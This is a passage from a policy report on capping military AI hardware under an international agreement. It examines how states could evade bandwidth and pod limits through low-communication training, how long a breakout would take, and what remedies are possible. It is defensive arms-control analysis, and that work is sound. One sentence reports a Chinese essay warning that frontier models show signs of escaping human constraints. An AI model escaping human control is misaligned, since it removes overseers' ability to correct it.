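| 46,000 | 15 hours | 12 days | 10 months | 4 years |

At the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, all these times would be 2.5 times shorter.

The fleet of 46,000 chips consists of about 360 pods. Together they perform 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than it took to train Grok 4. The cap has to prevent the pods from being used together to train one model.

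A state that openly left the agreement might not use its military chips for training, because it could use commercial data centers instead. The largest known data center, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the per-chip speed of Grok 4's training run, it could repeat that run in three weeks. The exempted military chips are more worrying as a place for secret training, because inspectors would watch the commercial data centers but not the military workloads.

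### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100, for China when American export rules still limited link speeds. Its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 GB/s, compared with 900 for the H100. In 2024 DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The training took about 54 days. By the usual rule, each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, only 15 percent less than the rate assumed here for an H100 with its full links. DeepSeek's engineers had to adapt their model and software, but the slower links evidently reduced training speed only slightly.

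A pod limit is very different from the export rules, which roughly halved the speed of links inside a server but left the network between servers alone. Each H800 could still send 400 gigabits per second over that network, so a group of 128 could send about 51 trillion bits per second to the rest of the cluster. The limit of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart propose is about 50 million times tighter, and even a limit of 100 megabytes per second would be over 60,000 times tighter.

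Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train if developers exchanged full gradients at every step over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that mild limits on links don't block frontier training, but it is little evidence that severe limits would fail too.

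### Training with little communication

However, developers do not have to exchange full gradients at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two groups with a reason to avoid doing so: large companies that want to train one model across several distant data centers, and communities that want to train models together over the internet. Both groups have made fast progress.

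The most impressive public result, from the second group, is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 72-billion-parameter model that up to 20 participants trained together over ordinary internet connections. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained separately for 30 steps, then sent each other updates compressed by a factor of 146. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule, nearly half the amount at which the MIRI draft bans training.

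The model scored about as well as Meta's Llama-2-70B on several tests and somewhat worse on others. Meta trained Llama-2-70B in an ordinary cluster on almost twice as many tokens and on different data, so the comparison is loose.

Google has tested a similar method with faster links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over the same links. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

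The table compares these runs with two simulations, the first from Google's technical paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and the second from *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Separate groups of chips | Link speed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 Mb/s in, 110 Mb/s out | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
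| Google, across the US | 12 billion | 8 | 2–5 Gb/s | About as fast as in one data center |
| Google, simulated | 5 billion | 8 | 0.84 Gb/s (198 Gb/s with conventional training) | 95% |
| *Unifying Local Communications*, simulated | 70 billion | 16 | 10–20 Gb/s | Over 80% |

The figure for Covenant-72B may be too high. The compression settings imply that each participant uploaded about 2 GB per round, which would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second, but Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds for all communication. Either the connections were faster than stated or the chips were idle for longer than reported.

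None of these runs involved anything like 360 pods, and quality falls as the number of groups grows because models trained separately diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computation. Extending the trend, it estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as one cluster. By the same rule, 360 pods would need about three times as much, and the ten-month run in the breakout table would take more than two and a half years even if the links caused no delay. Newer methods may reduce this penalty. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, found that exchanging fewer numbers with more partners works better when bandwidth is scarce, and that doing so also limited the loss of quality as the number of groups grew.

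Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than the supply of chips. It doubts that internet projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they cannot gather enough computing power. A defense ministry with 46,000 H100s would not have that problem, since its fleet would be about 20 times as fast as the largest active internet network that Epoch AI found in December 2025.

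### How slow the outgoing link would have to be

Scher and Thiergart based their limit on a rough guess that a cheating state could cut communication by a factor of 10,000. Covenant-72B, a public project that trained a model from scratch, has since cut it by a factor of about 2,200. Its participants communicated 30 times less often than usual and sent updates about 73 times smaller than 16-bit gradients. This saving is within a factor of five of the guess, which may have looked too cautious in 2024.

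The next table applies Covenant-72B's method to capped pods. In each round a participant trained on about 12 million tokens, which would take a pod of 128 H100s about 100 seconds. The pod would then have to send its 2 GB update. The calculation leaves out the time to receive updates, because many missions need a fast incoming link. It also leaves out the loss of quality from using many pods.

| Limit on outgoing data | What it would let a pod send | Slowdown in training | The ten-month run would take |
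|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Mb/s | Final answers from reasoning models | 1,600 times | 1,400 years |
| 1 Mb/s | A sixth of all the text it can write | 160 times | 140 years |
| 6 Mb/s | All the text it can write | 27 times | 23 years |
| 100 Mb/s | About 20 streams of generated video | 2.6 times | 2 years |

The second column assumes uncompressed text and the writing speed of H100s in LMSYS's test with DeepSeek R1.

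This leaves a workable range of roughly 0.1 to 6 megabits per second, at least with current methods. A pod rarely needs to send everything its models generate. A reasoning model, for example, has to send only its final answer. Agents that control software outside the pod send more, but mostly short commands. The limit would mainly hinder models that generate images or video, and armed forces seem to need those much less than models that analyze images or video.

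The slow link would hinder many frontier models more than the table suggests, because the size of an update depends on all of a model's parameters, while the arithmetic depends only on the active ones. K3 has 39 times as many parameters as Covenant-72B but needs only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. With the same method, a pod training K3 would therefore spend about 27 times as long sending data for each second of computing as a pod training Covenant-72B.

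How long the range stays open depends on further research. In Google's tests, storing each number in an update in 4 bits made almost no difference, but 2 bits raised the model's prediction error by 32 percent, which suggests that simple compression has a floor. Lidin and colleagues used 2-bit numbers successfully, but with a more elaborate method that sent only one number in 64 at a time and saved what it left out for later rounds. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such advances will ever make gradients as small as text, but they expect that the limit may have to change. The MIRI draft would also restrict research that endangers verification, which could include work on these methods, though published results would remain available.

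### Reinforcement learning

A slow outgoing link hinders reinforcement learning much less. Most of the chips in such a run only generate attempts, so they send out text and receive new versions of the model. A pod can do both over a slow outgoing link if its incoming link is fast.

Prime Intellect did this over the internet in a run called INTELLECT-2, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 separate machines, according to Epoch AI. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the model. Delays matter little in this kind of training because the generating machines can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

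If one capped pod adjusted a model for a year and others generated attempts in the same proportion, the run would use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is eight times the MIRI draft's limit for any training and 80 times its limit for further training of finished models, but 2 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4.

How much this matters depends on where future progress comes from. The cap blocks the most important step if labs still need huge initial training runs to advance the frontier, but it blocks much less if they can get most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about *synthetic data*, text that models write for other models to learn from. If producing that text became most of the cost of training, limits on links would do little to slow the work.

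### Better algorithms

A fixed cap also weakens as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. They find better ways to arrange a model's parameters, choose its training text and adjust it after each step.

Grok 4 illustrates how much these methods matter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

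Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* every year. If a model takes *C* FLOP today and a pod can perform *c* FLOP in a year, the pod will be able to train an equally capable model in a year's time after:

t = ln(*C* / *c*) / ln *g* years

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of *g* = 3, a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, after about 5 years, a single pod of 128 H100s could train a model in a year that matches the 2025 version of Grok 4. It could match the example model of K3's size after little more than 2 years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the pod could not reach Grok 4's level for about 14 years. For a cap meant to last decades, controlling research could therefore matter as much as choosing the right chips.

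The same progress also reduces the computing power the missions need. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, but a ministry that wanted only today's level of service could probably manage with far fewer chips each year. In practice it would want to use the freed chips to run better models and more agents, especially if a rival did.

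### Comparing the remedies

Negotiators could adjust the cap in at least four ways, and each one addresses a different weakness.

| Remedy | What it does best | Cost to the missions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pods | Slows training inside a pod | Large models fit poorly or not at all | Does not change breakout time |
| Ceiling on total exempted computing | Lengthens breakout time | Fewer agents | Each pod can train as much as before |
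| Periodic revision | Keeps up with better algorithms | Agencies may lose hardware they have paid for | Parties may not agree on changes |
| Limits on tuning | Restricts further training of existing models | Agencies have to share a few tuning pods | Hard to verify without seeing the workloads |

*Smaller pods* would allow a tighter bandwidth limit. A pod of 32 H100s generates a quarter as much text as one of 128 and so needs a quarter of the bandwidth, but its gradients are just as large. Negotiators could therefore make the link four times slower without affecting inference, and every exchange of gradients would take four times as long. The smaller pod would also need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Since 32 H100s barely hold K3, pods can't get much smaller unless agencies accept smaller models.

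A *ceiling on total computing* follows from the warning time that other states want. An agreement could exempt about 40,000 H100s and still ensure that a run of Grok 4's size would take at least a year after a breakout. That is slightly fewer than the 46,000 in the example, so the ministry could keep most of its agents but not all. For a year's warning before a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling would be about 80 chips, too few for a single pod of the proposed size. The ceiling should count computing power instead of chips, since 40,000 H100s are about as fast as 16,000 B300s.

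*Limits on tuning* are impossible to verify if the inspector is not allowed to see the workloads. A more practical version would allow tuning in only a few pods. One pod could run the tuning job described earlier, training a trillion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, more than 500 times a year. Five such pods would probably be enough for most ministries. On all other pods, the fingerprint device described earlier could keep out fully retrained models, although it would not detect training inside a pod.

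*Periodic revision* is the only one of the four that deals directly with better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and negotiators reduced the fleet at the same rate, it would shrink from 46,000 chips to about 1,700 after three years. Ministries would not welcome that, even if better software made up for part of the loss. Limits set by slow network links would at least be easier to revise than limits fixed in the chips.

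The procedure for revising the cap would matter as much as the numbers. If every change required unanimous consent, a state that benefited from a weakening cap could block any tightening. If the cap instead tightened automatically on a schedule unless the parties voted to delay it, that state would have to argue openly for more computing power.

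## Would states accept capped hardware even if it met their needs?

A defense ministry could find that capped pods run everything it needs and still advise its government not to sign, because governments also worry about what a rival might do later and about missions nobody has thought of yet. No government appears to have taken a public position on this bargain. The best evidence is what governments are building, what people in the AI industry are asking for, and how navies have treated a similar limit on reactor fuel. The calculations below are illustrations unless a source is named.

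### Why a state might refuse

The most obvious reason for a state to refuse capped hardware is fear that a rival will remove its own cap first. In the earlier example, a state with 46,000 H100s could finish a training run of Grok 4's size ten months after linking its pods. If a rival with an equal fleet noticed after one month and linked its own pods, it would finish one month later, which might be tolerable. But if the rival had bought chips that the manufacturer permanently separated into small sets, it would need new chips before it could start. Each side would therefore prefer a cap that it could lift as quickly as the other side could lift its own. Caps that rely on slow network links meet this need, but they also allow the fastest breakout.

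A country with a large commercial AI industry has less to fear from a rival's breakout. The United States could cap every military chip and still fall back on commercial sites like the one in New Carlisle. A country with few large commercial data centers has more reason to keep an uncapped military computer in reserve.

Future missions are harder to plan for. A list of military uses of AI written in 2024 would probably not have included a general-purpose model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei, whose company built the model, wrote in June that it had shown AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence" (Amodei). If there were a 5 percent chance each year of a new mission that the cap ruled out, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A right to renegotiate or withdraw would limit the harm from a wrong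 guess, but it would also make the agreement easier to leave.

Prestige matters most if the rules differ between countries. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from acquiring them. An AI agreement that let only the United States and China keep uncapped military clusters would invite the same complaint. An equal cap, however, could hurt the leading state's pride. In the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, Trump promised to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" (White House), which is hard to reconcile with an equal cap.

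States also distrust limits that someone else built into their equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator may have acted partly to gain bargaining power, but a hidden function that could slow a military's computers during a war would be a real weapon. The American rule that adversaries must not be able to disable military AI reflects the same fear. A limit outside the chip would cause less suspicion, because each state could build its own network equipment and let the other side examine it.

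### Why a state might accept

The best reason for a state to accept capped hardware is that its rival would be bound too. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have good reason to keep developing AI because of its economic and military value. That is plausible if neither can limit the other.

Whether an agreement could change this depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose it would most like to be the only one without a cap and least like to be the only one with a cap. If it prefers caps on both sides to no caps, it should sign as long as inspectors can detect cheating soon enough for it to respond. If it expects to win an unlimited race, it will prefer no caps, and better inspections will not persuade it to sign. The language of NSPM-11 suggests that the Trump administration expects to win.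 A government that is behind, or that thinks the race is dangerous, is more likely to sign.

A cap would also let a government avoid inspections of its secret workloads, and an intelligence chief might well accept slow links between pods for that reason alone. Most agency staff would notice little difference in their daily work.

Tight budgets may also make states more willing to accept capped hardware. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that on June 24, 2026, the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defense, but none of it was specifically for the AI software that Trump's directives required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company sells such software and would benefit from more funding. Still, a ministry that struggles to pay for running models gives up little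 by promising not to build its own training cluster.

### What the United States is building

American plans for secure computing show more interest in having plenty of powerful, flexible machines than in any particular use for them.

| Project | Announced size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High-security facilities ordered in NSPM-11 | None | Neither training nor inference named in the order |
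| Amazon data centers for US agencies | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Both |
| Amazon and Nvidia's classified "AI factories" | 100,000 GPUs | Neither named |
| CoreWeave and Leidos's classified cloud | None | Both |
| Data center at Fort Bliss, Texas | About 100 megawatts of computing at first, 3 gigawatts in total by 2029 | Neither named |
| Data center at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | About 1,200 acres of land | Neither named |

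In NSPM-11, Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for providing every national security agency with enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The wording covers both training and inference, although the phrase "to run" in the White House's fact sheet points toward inference.

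Another clause fits badly with capped hardware. It requires agencies to set up joint exchanges for sharing data and models across separate secure networks. With capped pods, agencies could share small adapters this way but not large, fully tuned models.

The companies are more explicit. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for government customers, including in its secret and top-secret regions. It listed one product for training and customizing models and another for deploying them. Amazon also markets its classified cloud to defense contractors for both running AI on classified data and training models on sensitive operational information.

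CoreWeave and Leidos intend their classified cloud for "training and inference workloads" (CoreWeave, 2026). But the companies have only "envisioned" features such as fine-tuning, cyber exercises and synthetic data generation, and they said the amount of computing would depend on missions and federal budgets. Vendors also have a reason to list every possible use, so these announcements do not show that an agency has ordered a large training run.

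In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced a plan to install 100,000 GPUs for federal work at the secret level and above. If each were as fast as a B300, together they would equal about 250,000 H100s. Linked in one cluster, they could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about two months. An agreement designed to give a year's warning of such a run could exempt only about 40,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the planned computing power. Some of the GPUs would serve civilian agencies, and they may be split among several sites. But if Amazon carries out the plan, an American government that joined such an agreement would have to remove most of these chips from secret work or let inspectors see what they were used for. It would be easier to agree on a ceiling before the chips are installed.

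### Data centers on Army land

The U.S. Army is short of money for computers but has plenty of land. It plans to let companies build commercial data centers on its bases in return for access to computing power, according to Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. The Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the investment firm Carlyle as the intended developer at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne at Dugway. The only military purpose it gives is more computing for soldiers.

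Carlyle would use most of the planned data center at Fort Bliss for its own business, and the military would get a more secure portion. Officials mentioned drone warfare, targeting and a database of soldiers' pay as military uses (Texas Tribune, 2026). Running AI for drones and targeting is mostly inference, and a pay database needs no AI. The Army hoped to open the site by the end of 2027 but had no final agreement with Carlyle as of April.

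If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the first 100 megawatts could power about 71,000 H100s. In a single cluster, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. The military's share of the full site is unknown, but a tenth of the site's 3 gigawatts would power about 214,000 H100s and shorten the run to about ten weeks.

In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine other bases for power plants with data centers, on 25-year leases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027 (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Each site must be able to restore its power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. This backup power would help a military keep its models running during a war, but it would be just as useful for a training run.

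These projects go against the most common advice in the verification proposals, which is to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. At Fort Bliss, foreign inspectors would have to enter an Army base to check Carlyle's commercial chips. The Army might object to the visits, or the government might be tempted to classify the whole complex as exempted defense compute. Negotiators could require a physical wall and separate networks between the two parts, but that is much easier to arrange before construction than after.

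### Calls to slow down

Some influential people also want the ability to slow AI development, although none of the prominent appeals of 2026 was a proposal about military computing. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Its 1,224 signers worked for frontier labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

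The letter asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Its central request does not mention armed forces, but any international tool for pacing AI would eventually have to deal with uninspected military chips. Research on such a tool could therefore help negotiators design a cap.

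In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed more specific rules in November, including outside testing of models, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These rules are for frontier labs and would affect the armed forces mainly by delaying the models they buy. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote in February of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified American networks. His position is compatible with a cap on military training, but he would probably want the missions to continue.

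That November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay's appearance in such an authoritative journal suggests that at least some people in the Party take the danger seriously, though that is still far from offering to limit the army's computers.

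### Naval reactor fuel

Nuclear-powered warships are a useful precedent because similar questions arise about whether a military can keep their fuel away from inspectors and whether a less dangerous fuel would be good enough.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants usually need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. The US Navy fuels its submarines and aircraft carriers with uranium enriched to more than 90 percent. France fuels its own with low-enriched uranium, similar to the fuel in ordinary power plants.

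Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all their nuclear material. However, the treaty does not forbid them from using this material in warships, and the standard safeguards agreement from the early 1970s lets them withdraw naval fuel from inspection. A country that does so must promise not to use the fuel in weapons, tell the agency the amount and composition of the fuel it withdraws, and return the fuel to inspection when the military use ends. The agency gets no say over the military activity and no classified information about it.

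Negotiators could exempt defense computing on very similar terms, with the number of chips and their connections in place of the amount and composition of the fuel.

Nobody knows how well the naval exemption would work in practice. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan before withdrawing any fuel from safeguards. Australia plans to acquire American and British designs, and Brazil is building its own. Both have since opened talks with the IAEA on the necessary arrangements.

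The main danger is that a state could divert submarine fuel to a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and an American-style submarine core probably contains several hundred kilograms. French-style fuel is low-enriched, so a state would have to enrich it further, which takes time and equipment. But by the standard formula for enrichment, fuel enriched to 4.5 percent has already received about 70 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Low-enriched fuel therefore delays misuse but does not prevent it, much as slow links delay a large training run.

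The American navy is not using this exemption because the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not have to put its naval fuel under inspection. The pressure to change fuel has come mostly from Congress and arms control experts, who fear that the American example gives other countries an excuse to produce weapons-grade uranium.

The Navy's objections are about performance. Its newer attack submarines can run for their whole planned life of 33 years without refueling. In a 1995 report to Congress, its reactor office argued that low-enriched fuel in a core of the same size would last only about a quarter as long, and that keeping the same lifetime would require a core with roughly three times the volume and a larger submarine. In 2016 the office estimated that developing a better low-enriched fuel would take about 15 years and $1 billion, with no guarantee of success, and that designing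 a reactor for it would take about another decade. It thought the fuel was more likely to suit carriers than submarines. In 2018, the secretaries of energy and the navy told Congress that they did not want to pursue the idea because the reactors would be less capable and more expensive.

France accepts more frequent refueling, about once every ten years, and builds its submarines with large hatches that make the work easier. Suppose a submarine with a 30-year life is refueled twice, and each refueling adds six months to its time in the shipyard. It loses one year in 30. A navy with 50 submarines would need about 1.7 more to make up for this, which would cost about $7 billion at $4 billion each. That is a lot of money, but the navy could still carry out its missions.

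The French fleet shows that nuclear submarines can run without weapons-grade fuel, but the US Navy still uses it. Armed forces and governments that value a performance margin may insist on keeping it even after others have shown that the mission doesn't require it. American intelligence agencies could likewise reject capped pods even after seeing proof that their work would fit on them.

The French example is weak evidence that states would accept a cap in a negotiation. France chose low-enriched fuel largely because it could use its civilian enrichment industry and save money. It did not give up a better fuel to reassure a rival. Defense ministries might likewise buy capped hardware more readily if it were cheaper. Leaving out the fast network between pods would save some money, though chips are the larger expense.

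States may also resist capped chips less than low-enriched fuel. A submarine captain would notice having to refuel more often, but a pod with fast internal links can answer an analyst's question as quickly as before. A navy is also committed to its choice of reactor for 30 years or more, while a data center usually replaces its chips after several years. Governments could therefore agree to cap one generation of chips and see whether their missions suffered before deciding about the next.
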